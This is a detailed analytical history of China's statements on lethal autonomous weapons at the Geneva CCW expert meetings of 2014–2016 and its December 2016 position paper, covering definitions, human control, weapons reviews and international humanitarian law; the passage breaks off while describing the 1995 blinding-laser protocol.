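# China's statements on autonomous weapons at the Geneva expert meetings, 2014–2016

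## The Geneva talks and China's first statements, 2013–2014

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets on their own after a person activates them. Since 2013 governments have debated whether to ban them, restrict them or leave them to the existing laws of war. Most of that debate has taken place in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who held informal expert meetings in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. China took part from the start and submitted a position paper in December 2016. Its first statements, in 2013 and 2014, were short and committed it to very little.

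### The Convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty dating from 1980. Its main text holds general provisions, and five separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. It aims to limit weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately. Parties can deal with a new weapon by adding a protocol, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. The treaty had 118 parties in November 2014, according to the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014). China is a party to the Convention and all five protocols.

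The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, which means only that nobody objects. VCDNP (2018), a Vienna centre for disarmament research, points out that a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can outvote a reluctant minority. A state can let a CCW proposal through by staying quiet, without endorsing it, so its agreement to a mandate is weak evidence of enthusiasm.

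China had recently shown how much it cared about this rule. In April 2013 it abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote. Its delegate explained that China did not want arms control treaties pushed through the Assembly and would support a text that all parties had accepted. The explanation appears in *China* (2014), a country report by a Beijing law professor in the Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law.

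### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Autonomous weapons first came before governments as a human rights matter. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on such weapons and proposed a high-level panel to study them. About two dozen states responded, each with three minutes to speak.

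China's delegate, Cui Wei, was one of them. Wareham (2013) transcribed his remarks from the UN webcast, in the interpreter's English, in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’*. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. Cui thanked Heyns and took note of his analysis. He said that the issue touched on military development, science and technology, international peace, arms control, humanitarian law and human rights law, and was "highly complex". He added that international study was still at a very early stage, and that more was needed "to consider actions to be taken in the future".

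Cui said nothing for or against the moratorium, the panel or a ban, and he did not say which body should take the matter up. Pakistan, by contrast, wanted a ban, and the United Kingdom was the only state to oppose one openly. France and Brazil proposed the CCW as the place for further talks, and the European Union, Austria and the United States all thought the Council ill suited to the job. The press summary by UN Geneva (2013) reduces Cui's remarks to one line, that the issue was complex and needed further study. This is fair, but it omits his mention of future action, the only hint that anything might follow from the study.

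In October sixteen states spoke in favour of the CCW in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. France was to chair the CCW's annual meeting that November and had made clear it would seek a mandate there. At that meeting, on 14 November, Ambassador Wu Haitao made China's second statement on the subject, which is quoted in the Yearbook. Wu noted growing humanitarian concern about "unmanned military platforms including lethal 'autonomous robots'". He added, "Generally speaking, China is open to relevant discussions under the CCW framework." Because the legal, humanitarian and military factors were complicated, he wanted in-depth study of definition, scope and the application of the law, "so as to gradually build consensus".

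This went further than Cui had in May, since China now accepted a forum. It also made the subject a little less clear, because unmanned platforms include remotely piloted drones, which Heyns's definition left out.

The next day the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) reproduces the mandate, which was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, within the Convention's objectives and purposes. The experts had no power to negotiate, and the French chair would write the report "under his own responsibility", so no state had to endorse its conclusions. China, like any other party, could have blocked even this limited mandate but did not.

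### The terms in dispute

Just before the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2014) noted that there was no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS). The ICRC had held its own expert meeting in March, for which it used a working description that it repeated in *Autonomous weapons* (2014). This covered any weapon that can independently select and attack targets, but excluded weapons whose "critical functions" (selecting and attacking targets) a human operator controls remotely. Some weapons already in service might fit that description, whereas many governments took LAWS to mean something that did not exist yet.

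International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought and rests chiefly on the 1949 Geneva Conventions, their 1977 Additional Protocols and custom. Two of its rules came up constantly in the talks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Better sensors might make distinction easier, since it is partly a problem of recognition. But proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit, and critics of autonomous weapons doubted that a machine could ever do this.

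A weapons review is a state's legal check on a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to conduct one, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Some delegations thought such reviews, if done properly, would be enough to deal with autonomous weapons.

"Meaningful human control" was the newest of the terms. Heyns had come close to it in May 2013, when he told the Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons* reported. Article 36, a British group named after the provision on weapons reviews, used its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) to ask states to make meaningful human control "over individual attacks" an explicit legal requirement. Under that wording, it would not be enough for a commander to send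 out a machine and leave it to find its own targets. According to Acheson's *Meaningful deliberation* (2014), campaigners thought such control required the people responsible to know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and to have room to reason morally before the attack. How to measure any of this remained open. China later raised doubts about the phrase, but no account of the 2014 meeting records it taking a view.

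### The meeting of 13–16 May 2014

Most of the surviving information about China's part in the meeting comes from campaigners for a ban. The fullest account is Wareham's 2014 report, which draws on notes by her own team and by Reaching Critical Will. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and belongs to the same campaign. Wareham calls her country summaries "thumbnail descriptions" and refers readers to the UN's website for texts and audio. UN Geneva's official account, *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes*, reports no state's position.

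The notes seem reliable on the main points. Wareham's transcript of the 2013 debate agrees with the UN's summary of Cui's statement, and her 2014 report includes a Chinese complaint about the campaigners themselves, which a partisan note-taker could easily have left out. The notes are less reliable on exact wording, because they summarize the statements and quote only a few words, which the note-taker may have heard through an interpreter. The audio is a better source for any argument that depends on those words.

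Representatives of 86 governments attended the meeting, which opened on 13 May with a general exchange of views. Thirty countries spoke in that exchange. China did not, and both Wareham and Fihn (2014), in *A cautiously optimistic first day*, remarked on this.

China spoke for the first time that afternoon, in the session on technology. Two experts, Raja Chatila and Paul Scharre, had explained what autonomy means in a machine, and Wareham lists China among ten states that spoke afterwards. She does not record what it said, which is unfortunate because the discussion was about how to define autonomy, the point China kept returning to later.

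Two roboticists then debated whether anyone should build such weapons. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that robots might one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers, and so save civilian lives. He thought a ban was premature but supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and found out whether the humanitarian benefits were real. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to comply with the principle of distinction. He said proportionality requires the judgment of an experienced commander.

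In reply to Arkin, a Chinese delegate expressed concern that "we're trying to design even more lethal ways of killing", and said that the General Assembly's first resolution had set the goal of "general and complete disarmament". (That resolution, of January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy and aimed to eliminate weapons of mass destruction; the Assembly took up the phrase about general and complete disarmament in 1959.) Wareham notes that the delegate was speaking in his personal capacity, so his remark is evidence of his own view and not of Chinese support for the campaign. Nothing else the Chinese delegation said that week, including its official statements, was as sympathetic to it.

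China made its first substantive intervention as a state on the afternoon of 14 May, after the legal scholars Nils Melzer, Matthew Waxman and Marco Sassòli had spoken. All three held, with variations, that existing law could handle autonomous weapons and that such weapons were not unlawful in themselves. China began by complaining that a non-governmental organisation had described it as "hesitant" about the mandate, and said it had in fact "vigorously contributed" to the decision of the previous November. Wareham does not identify the text, but it was almost certainly Fihn's editorial in that day's issue of Reaching Critical Will's newsletter, which campaigners handed out to delegates. Fihn had written that China and Russia "seemed the most hesitant" about the decision to convene the meeting.

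The public record partly supports the complaint. Wu's statement of November 2013 says that China was open to discussion, and China let the mandate pass when it could have stopped it. But nothing in Wu's text amounts to vigorous support. If China pressed for the mandate, it did so in private, where neither Fihn's impression nor China's denial can be checked. The exchange does show that China minded being seen as an obstacle.

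The delegation then turned to the law. It said that technological advances do not always bring benefits, and asked how anyone could ascertain the legality of autonomous weapons that do not yet exist, or prejudge how armed forces might use them. This uncertainty weakened both the campaigners' claim that the weapons could never comply with IHL and the panel's confidence, since both depended on machines that nobody had built. The ICRC had made the same criticism of the panel earlier in the session, when it said that the presentations rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". China did not say what followed from its question, but other states drew conclusions from the same uncertainty. The United States focused on the burden of proof, asking on what basis anyone could declare a weapon illegal in itself if it can be used lawfully. Israel, the next morning, wanted each system assessed case by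 case.

Wareham records no Chinese intervention in the session on ethics, the second legal session or the session on military operations. China spoke again in the closing session on 16 May. It called the meeting "rich" and said that the subject had "deeper questions" and was "more complicated than expected". It said that many countries were still working out their policies, and that the delegation needed to take the discussion back to its capital before it could see the next steps clearly. China also said that it is difficult to review existing or future weapons of this kind when, in the garbled English of the notes, "we don't know what want to review and evaluate".

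The remark about reviews was the closest China came to making an argument that week, and it is only partly right. A state conducting an Article 36 review examines a particular weapon, with specifications and test results, and can judge whether soldiers could use it lawfully without first defining LAWS. An agreed definition matters when states want to act together, for example to compare their reviews or write rules for the whole class. Australia had raised a related difficulty two days earlier, when it asked whether states might disagree about whether a given weapon was autonomous. Belarus, speaking last, agreed with China that the discussion had to settle what these weapons are, by their characteristics if they could not be defined. The summary of China's remarks contains no such proposal, so China probably said more than the notes record.

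Pakistan, by contrast, took a firm position. It called the weapons illegal, inhumane and unaccountable, and asked for an immediate moratorium and a new CCW protocol to ban them. It considered national reviews inadequate because each state conducts its own. It was even wary of meaningful human control if states meant it as a substitute for a ban.

The United States was just as definite on the other side. It saw nothing in the customary principles of IHL that would prohibit autonomy in weapons, and it suggested that greater precision might spare civilians. It described a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it objected that "meaningful human control" did not capture the full range of what people do in developing and using a weapon. Acheson observed in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that on the last day only India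 and the United States seemed hesitant to endorse the concept. The United States was nearly as wary of definitions as China but, unlike China, laid out a national policy. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that both France and the United States thought it premature to formulate a definition.

Russia's position was closest to China's. It too found more questions than answers, saw "no need to hurry" and deferred its decision on further work until the parties met in November. But Russia, unlike China, said which format it would prefer if the talks continued and offered a reading of humanitarian law. It said the law was written for human beings, which made it more important where the weapon itself has autonomy.

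The notes fit two explanations. China may have wanted to keep its options open while it watched others commit themselves, or it may not yet have worked out a policy, as it said. The second is plausible, since Canada also told the meeting that it had not fully developed a position, and New Zealand's delegate said that he could not convey a detailed one.

No Chinese text on autonomous weapons from 2014 has been found to settle the question. The Yearbook's next annual report, also titled *China*, has no entry on the subject among its arms control items. It does print a Chinese statement to the CCW dated 14 November 2014, but the statement matches the general part of Wu's 2013 speech and cites the same web page, so the date must be a mistake.

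The parties met again in Geneva from 11 to 14 November 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* lists China among the speakers in the general debate, but not among the seventeen states that spoke under the item on LAWS. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reports that the states that did speak were sharply divided. But the parties agreed to hold another informal meeting of experts from 13 to 17 April 2015.

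## China's statements at the 2015 and 2016 expert meetings

The second expert meeting ran from 13 to 17 April 2015. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired it, and 90 governments attended. China, which had not taken part in the opening debate in 2014, did so in 2015 and also spoke in seven of the eight sessions that followed.

China's written statements seem to cover only part of what it said at the 2015 meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) has entries for China in Monday's opening debate and Friday's closing exchange, but none for the sessions on human control, law and ethics, where it made its most distinctive remarks. The meeting had no live webcast, and the main source for those sessions is again Wareham, whose report on the week draws on posted statements and on notes by campaigners and a Harvard law student.

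### Risk and precaution

On the first day China called the "prospect of cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons "worrisome". It feared the weapons would upset the international strategic balance and affect arms control, and thought it "better to take precautionary measures than deal with the aftermath". In 2014 only a delegate speaking for himself had expressed this much alarm.

The worry about cold-blooded killing applies even to a weapon that always hits a lawful target, because it would still kill without feeling anything. Defenders of autonomy see this lack of feeling as an advantage, since soldiers commit some of their crimes out of fear or rage. Israel told the meeting that "prudent" use of such weapons might promote compliance with the law, and Canada asked about the dignity of the people whose lives the weapons could save. Wareham records no Chinese answer to either point.

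On Thursday China explained why it feared for the strategic balance, saying that developing countries do not have these weapons and would become their victims. The same afternoon it asked Jean-Marc Rickli of King's College London about swarming, which the delegate took to mean the massed use of such weapons "like insects in a swarm to attack a country or a city". The argument about victims is plausible, because a government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers and so may go to war more readily against an opponent that lacks such weapons. But it is an odd argument for China to make on its own behalf, because China was much more likely than most developing countries to build the weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom each said that they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and the United States and Israel openly kept the option, but China apparently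 said neither.

China's preference for precaution was new. The year before, it had asked how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not yet exist, a question that could justify waiting as well as acting. Now it seemed to consider acting too late worse than acting too early. Sri Lanka reasoned in the same way ("prevention is always better than cure") and concluded that the CCW had to discuss a pre-emptive ban. China did not draw that conclusion or name any precaution it wanted states to take.

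### Human control

"Meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners had brought to the 2014 meeting, came up all week. Wareham counts 18 of the 32 states in the opening debate as interested in it. (Her footnote names 19, but Greece is missing from her list of speakers.) On Tuesday afternoon China acknowledged the support for the concept, but said that states which had not spoken were not necessarily in favour and that nobody should jump to the conclusion that everyone was.

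The numbers support China's point, since the 18 governments were a fifth of those attending. The point also mattered for procedure because the CCW decides by consensus, so silence normally allows a text to pass. Biontino was summarizing the debate during the week for a report to the CCW's annual meeting in November. If he had written that states were converging on human control, later negotiators could have treated the matter as partly settled. China was probably trying to prevent that, although the notes don't record its motive.

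Even some of the 18 had reservations. Switzerland, which is on the list, called meaningful human control "an ethical not legal issue" and said that words like meaningful, effective and adequate have "no meaning by themselves". Other states were more openly sceptical:

- France found the notion "too vague" and suggested looking at how predictable a weapon is.
- India said that its doubts had "deepened", because the meaning, purpose and implications of the phrase were all unclear.
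- Pakistan was "equally confused" by the phrase, and asked whether a machine should have the power to take human life at all.
- The United States repeated its objection of 2014, added that the phrase could be ambiguous, and still preferred to speak of human judgment.

Of these states, Pakistan was calling for a ban, while France and the United States had not asked for any new law. China's remark is consistent with either position because it was about how many states supported the phrase, not its merits.

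The idea behind the phrase had wider support than its wording. Russia still had questions about the word "meaningful", but spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control" over weapons. By Friday, the ICRC saw broad agreement that humans must keep control of selecting and attacking targets. The notes contain no Chinese objection to this. In its December 2016 paper, China asked for a strict definition of the human role.

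### A ban, weapons reviews and existing law

Two of the three experts in Wednesday's legal session, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued that existing law was sufficient. They rejected both a ban and a moratorium, and recommended national weapons reviews instead. China asked those who thought a ban inappropriate what disadvantages it would have, and objected that some of their examples were "not comparable to autonomous weapons". It later asked again about the "downside of a ban", and about what these weapons would mean for states that could not acquire them.

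Opponents of a ban usually ask campaigners to show that new law is necessary, but China was asking the opponents to show that it would do harm. A country that will never own such weapons would give up nothing under an effective ban and would face one less threat.

Wareham does not record what the experts replied, but a ban has a possible drawback that should have worried China in particular. If nobody can say exactly what an autonomous weapon is, a treaty might prohibit systems that states already rely on. The United Kingdom told the meeting that a few of its defensive weapons could operate in an automatic mode, with a person setting the limits. A year later it said it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". China could hardly have dismissed this objection, because it had complained in 2014 that states did not know what they were trying to review.

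China also asked why states had established the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the duty to review weapons already existed. The duty does predate both treaties, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I dates from 1977, the CCW from 1980 and the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1993. *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), by the campaign group Article 36, gives China's question some historical support. According to the group, the CCW's negotiating history indicates that states created it partly because they realised that national reviews would not be enough and they would also need a place to ban or restrict weapons together.

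This shows that reviews are not always enough, but it does not prove that they fail for autonomous weapons. A reviewer applies existing law, including any treaty that bans the weapon, but cannot create a new prohibition. Human Rights Watch (2014) therefore wanted both reviews and a ban, and suggested that reviews could help identify when a technology was about to fall under the ban. It also noted that many states conduct no reviews and that few, if any, conduct them openly.

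China made its most contentious legal remark in Thursday's session on ethics and human rights, when it called LAWS "an entirely new phenomenon" and said that states could not assume that existing IHL automatically applied to these weapons, since they "could be legitimized".

Taken literally, the remark is hard to defend. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), from the same day, gives the standard reply that LAWS are no exception and that anyone who uses them must obey existing law. The United Kingdom had said on Wednesday that IHL was the framework for all weapons systems in armed conflict. Distinction and proportionality are rules about attacks, whatever weapon the attacker uses. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian law covers weapons of the future as well as those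 of the past. Otherwise the duty to review new weapons would make no sense, because there would be no law to review them against. If IHL did not apply to autonomous weapons, armies would also be freer to use them, which is the opposite of what China said it wanted.

But China's concern about legitimacy does not depend on the literal claim. If states ask only whether a weapon can meet the rules on distinction and proportionality, a machine that passes that test is lawful, and the question of whether machines should kill people at all never comes up. Greece described the difficulty more clearly than China did. It asked what the legal basis for prohibiting these weapons would be if they could comply fully with IHL. It could think only of the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers the case.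 Greece doubted that such a general principle could support new binding rules.

China's remark makes most sense as a claim that existing law may be insufficient. Many others held that view. Norway found it difficult to see how autonomous weapons could meet the rules on precautions, proportionality and distinction, and Bolivia doubted that existing law was enough. An interpreter or note-taker could also easily confuse "does not apply" with "is not enough". China's meaning cannot be confirmed without the delegation's own text, and the remark is weak evidence that China ever thought autonomous weapons lay outside the law.

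### Transparency, representation and other forums

Several Western states wanted the next step to be transparency. The United Kingdom had proposed openness about weapons development, military doctrine and review procedures, and Germany thought the CCW could provide a framework for it. On Friday China called this focus "premature", a word India, Russia and Belarus also used. Russia argued that nobody had fully defined the subject. India added that discussing transparency alone would legitimise the production of these weapons, a concern similar to China's about IHL.

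The objection about definitions is not decisive. Ian Anthony of SIPRI had just suggested that governments begin with the critical functions of automated weapons already in service, which they could discuss without agreeing on what LAWS are. China's position is also hard to reconcile with what it had said on Monday. A state that prefers acting early to dealing with the aftermath might be expected to welcome exchanging information, which is about the mildest precaution available.

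China had a better case on representation. It said that few developing countries were in the room, which made it difficult to know what the majority thought. It wanted "more representative and universal" discussions that involved every party to the CCW, with geographical rotation in the choice of chairmen, coordinators and experts. The list of speakers supports the complaint. Thirty experts addressed the meeting, and only one, Monika Chansoria of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in Delhi, came from an institution in a developing country, going by the affiliations on Reaching Critical Will's list. (Christof Heyns, a South African, spoke as a UN rapporteur.) France had chaired the first meeting and Germany the second. The request also served China's interests, since a wider choice of chairmen and experts would have given less room to the Western governments and academics who had shaped the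 debate so far.

Finally, China asked whether the CCW was the only place to discuss the matter. Given the far-reaching implications, it said, "perhaps we cannot exclude discussion on this in other forums." Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and Sierra Leone said similar things, mostly with human rights bodies in mind, but China did not say which forum it meant. On Wednesday it had said that LAWS were a "future system", so it was too soon to conclude whether they would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. If they turned out to be weapons of mass destruction, a convention on conventional weapons would be the wrong place to discuss them, so the two remarks may be connected. China's openness to other forums did not last, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS.

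### The meeting of 11–15 April 2016

In November 2015 the parties agreed to hold a third informal meeting, again chaired by Biontino. Its mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016), for the first time allowed the experts to agree by consensus on recommendations for the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. The parties hold review conferences about every five years to decide on future work.

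On 4 April 2016, a week before the experts met, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei told the UN Disarmament Commission in New York that states should "intensively study and properly address the relevant concerns" through comprehensive and inclusive discussions. His words appear in *Correspondents' Reports* (2016), the China entry in that year's Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law.

China said a good deal in Geneva, but the record of what it said is thin. UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), the log of Monday afternoon's sound recording, lists three remarks by China, including one of just over four minutes in the general debate. Other UN Geneva logs list ten minutes on definitions on Tuesday afternoon, four and a half minutes on weapons reviews on Wednesday morning, and three short remarks in the closing session. The total is about 26 minutes,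 but the logs give only the times, not what China said. Wareham's summary is a few sentences long and omits the statement in the general debate.

On Monday, after experts had described current technology, China said that many people, including Stephen Hawking, feared that artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. Hawking's warning was about artificial intelligence in general, so it is of little help in judging whether a particular weapon is safe.

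Ten states set out definitions on Tuesday. China, India and Russia declined to, and China stressed how difficult it was to define these weapons. In 2015 it had asked what their inherent feature was, if not intelligence. In 2016 it asked whether states could find something "agreeable to all" on a system's functions, characteristics, effectiveness, targets and scenarios of use, which together outline what a definition would have to cover.

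On Wednesday China expanded on its doubts about weapons reviews. It saw value in them but spoke of failures and "deficiencies" in using them as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and it asked whether biological and cyber weapons were reviewed before use. Brazil agreed with China. India asked the states that conduct reviews how often they had rejected a weapon. The criticism was fair, because a government has an incentive to approve its own weapons. Article 36 (2016) counted only six states that had given even a short outline of their review procedures in the LAWS discussions. Wareham's notes do not show China describing its own procedures.

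In her entry for Thursday of the 2016 meeting, Wareham writes that China repeated a proposal, first made in 2015, "to preemptively ban certain evil weapons". Her report on the 2015 meeting contains no such proposal, only the remark about precaution and the questions about the downside of a ban. Either the note-takers missed the proposal in 2015, or they mistook a looser remark in 2016 for one. "Certain evil weapons" need not mean all LAWS, and Wareham did not include China in her list of 14 states in favour of a ban.

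The experts finished on Friday by recommending that the Review Conference consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a more formal body whose tasks would include looking for a working definition. The text used the phrase "appropriate human involvement", Biontino's compromise between "meaningful human control" and "human judgment", the term the United States preferred. China spoke for 25 seconds, according to the UN Geneva log, and said that it was not satisfied with the recommendations but could live with them. The consultations on the text were off the record, so China's objections are unknown.

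In *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) complained that China and Russia had spent the meetings reacting to other states and "interrogating their motivations" without offering positions of their own. This is true of China on the main question of whether to ban, regulate or permit the weapons, but it is less fair on weapons reviews, where China took a clear position and explained why.

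### The preparatory committee of August–September 2016

China took a more definite position when the parties met from 31 August to 2 September to prepare the Review Conference. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) lists it among 27 states that explicitly endorsed a GGE in 2017. The United States thought a formal group was premature and Russia was similarly cautious, so China was now more willing than either to move to formal talks.

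China also pursued two of its earlier complaints. It supported Pakistan's request for geographical rotation in appointing the GGE's chair. Pakistan also objected to how prominently the draft declaration for the Review Conference featured weapons reviews, arguing that the CCW is about collective responsibility while reviews are commitments by individual states. China agreed that the declaration did not need to highlight them so much. Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to keep the language, and the ICRC called reviews a "logical and necessary element" of carrying out the Convention.

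On 21 October, Li Chunjie told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that China supported further in-depth discussion "under the appropriate arms control framework", so that countries could gradually reach consensus and "jointly address the challenges caused by LAWS". He did not say which framework he meant or how countries would address the challenges.

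## The position paper of December 2016

China's *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) is dated 12 December 2016, the day the conference opened in Geneva. The paper is little more than 500 words long, but in it China supports a legally binding protocol, which goes further than anything it is on record as saying in the previous three years. On 21 October, in the statement that *Correspondents' Reports* reprints, China had asked only for more discussion.

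The English text is available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, which labels it an unofficial copy and warns that footnotes may be missing. The English is rough in places: it refers to "the 1949 Geneva Convention", though there are four, and lists a principle of "restriction", presumably the rule that armies do not have an unlimited choice of weapons. The main proposals are clear enough, but arguments that depend on a single word, such as "doubtful" or "effectively", are less reliable because the translator may have chosen the word.

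### Part I: definition first

China calls the definition and scope of LAWS "the precondition and basis for discussion on its other aspects". It wanted states to concentrate on three questions:

1. What levels of autonomy are there, and by what criteria can anyone tell them apart?
2. How do automation, autonomy and remote control differ, and how are they related?
3. What part do people play in the weapon's operation, and in what way?

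The terms in the second question have no settled meanings. Usually, "remote control" means that a person makes the decisions from a distance, "automated" means that a machine follows fixed rules and responds to the same input in the same way, and "autonomous" means that a machine interprets its surroundings and works out for itself how to reach a goal.

On scope, China asked states to distinguish civilian from military uses, offensive from defensive, anti-personnel from "auxiliary", and lethal from non-lethal. It did not say which of these the definition should cover. Civilian and non-lethal machines presumably fall outside it, given the name LAWS, but it is unclear whether defensive weapons do too. "Auxiliary" is also an odd opposite for "anti-personnel". If it means support work such as carrying supplies, a weapon that attacks tanks fits neither category.

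China made agreement on a definition a precondition for discussing anything else. Because the forum works by consensus, any party that disliked where the talks were heading could delay them by disagreeing about the definition. There is still a good case for starting with definitions. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that nobody had produced a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons, and that people often mixed up legal, ethical and political arguments as a result. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, regards the lack of a definition as one of the main obstacles to any international response.

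Under the third question, in the paper's best-known passage, China says that the human role "requires a strict definition" and that "vague concepts" such as "human judgement" or "meaningful human control" cannot replace one. China thus rejects both the American formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the campaigners' formula, "meaningful human control". The complaint is fair, because an engineer cannot work out from "appropriate" or "meaningful" whether a person has to approve each target.

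China was objecting to the wording, though, and not arguing that weapons could do without people. It didn't offer a strict definition of its own, which might have demanded more human involvement than "meaningful human control" does, or less. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), Qiao-Franco and Bode found "many shades of grey" in Chinese thinking about people and machines. Nor was China a steady supporter of the campaigners' phrase, although the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* says Beijing has "consistently maintained" that LAWS must remain under meaningful human control.

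### An illustration: a ship's gun and a hunting drone

Two weapons, which are not an example from the paper, show how much the answers matter. One is a warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The other is a drone that flies over an area looking for people to kill. Both are military, so the civilian category does not help tell them apart.

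| The paper's question | Ship's missile-defence gun | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | Detects, tracks and fires by itself once the crew turns it on | Searches for hours and selects its own victims |
| Automation, autonomy or remote control | Automated: it applies fixed rules about speed and course | Autonomous if it interprets what it sees; automated if it simply fires at any warm, upright shape |
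| Human role | The crew turns it on under threat and can turn it off | A commander picks the area and the time, and may be able to recall it |
| Offensive or defensive | Defensive, even on a ship that is on its way to attack | Offensive, unless it is guarding a base or a border |
| Anti-personnel or auxiliary | Neither | Anti-personnel |
| Lethal or non-lethal | Aims at missiles, but could kill the crew of an aircraft | Lethal, unless it carries a stun weapon |

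If states define LAWS as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, both weapons qualify, and a ban would deprive navies of a defence they already rely on. The ICRC accepted in *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), the Chinese version of its views for the April meeting, that this broad definition includes some existing weapons, but considered that an advantage because states could study real cases. Defensive systems are the most common autonomous weapons, according to Al Qubaisi's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025).

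Excluding automated weapons from a ban would allow the gun, but also the crudest version of the drone, which is probably the most dangerous to civilians. Requiring a person to approve every target would prohibit both weapons, while requiring only that a person start the weapon and be able to stop it would allow both. Exempting defensive weapons would allow the gun and prohibit the drone, as most people would want, but a drone sent to patrol a border could also count as defensive.

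A very narrow definition might cover neither weapon. In 2018 China proposed a definition that included the impossibility of termination, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts. A drone with a working recall button would fall outside it. The treaty sentence "states shall not use LAWS" could therefore forbid both weapons, one or neither, depending on the definition.

### Part II: the law and its gap

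In Part II, China accepts that IHL should govern the use of LAWS "in principle", so its 2015 remark about IHL is unlikely to have meant that the weapons lay outside the law. China then lists three problems: it "remains doubtful" whether such a weapon is capable of distinction, the weapon is "incapable of proportionate decisions", and it makes accountability difficult.

The paper does not explain the point about accountability, but the problem is familiar. Under IHL, commanders are expected to answer for violations. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that responsibility becomes much harder to assign when a weapon is highly but not fully autonomous. The commander may not have foreseen the attack, and the programmer may not even know of the place where it happened.

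The claim about proportionality is the boldest of the three and the hardest to support. China gives no evidence for it. By China's own account, the weapons in question have no agreed definition, and most states say they do not exist. In May 2014 China had asked how anyone could judge the legality of such weapons, and the same question applies to this claim.

The duty to weigh civilian harm falls on the people who plan and order an attack, so the claim, even if true, does not by itself make using the weapon illegal. A captain who turns on the missile-defence gun in an empty stretch of ocean can judge in advance that there are no civilians to harm, but a commander who sends the drone over a town for six hours cannot, because people move. Whether the machine needs to make proportionate decisions therefore depends on how people use it, which China left open in Part I.

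In the paper, China objects to weapons reviews more briefly and clearly than in its speeches. It says that reviews have "a positive role", but that they vary from state to state and their findings have no binding legal force. Both points are right as far as other countries are concerned, since one government can find a weapon unlawful while a neighbour reviewing the same weapon reaches the opposite conclusion and keeps it. But China has done little to make reviews more useful. It is bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, yet the Lieber Institute finds that China offers "precious little visibility" into its own process, and notes that other major powers also share little about the LAWS they are building.

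China supports a binding protocol on how states use LAWS, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, to close what it calls a "legal gap". The protocol would replace each state's separate judgment with one rule for every state that joined.

IHL can already govern LAWS and still leave the gap China describes, since the general rules apply but give uncertain answers. Sweden made a similar argument about lasers in 1994. It believed that blinding people with lasers was already illegal, but argued that a general principle "does not suffice" when states need a definite answer about a new weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* quotes the Swedish paper and uses the argument to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

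### What the laser protocol bans

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV, has four articles. Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use other lasers, including by training their troops. Article 4 defines permanent blindness.

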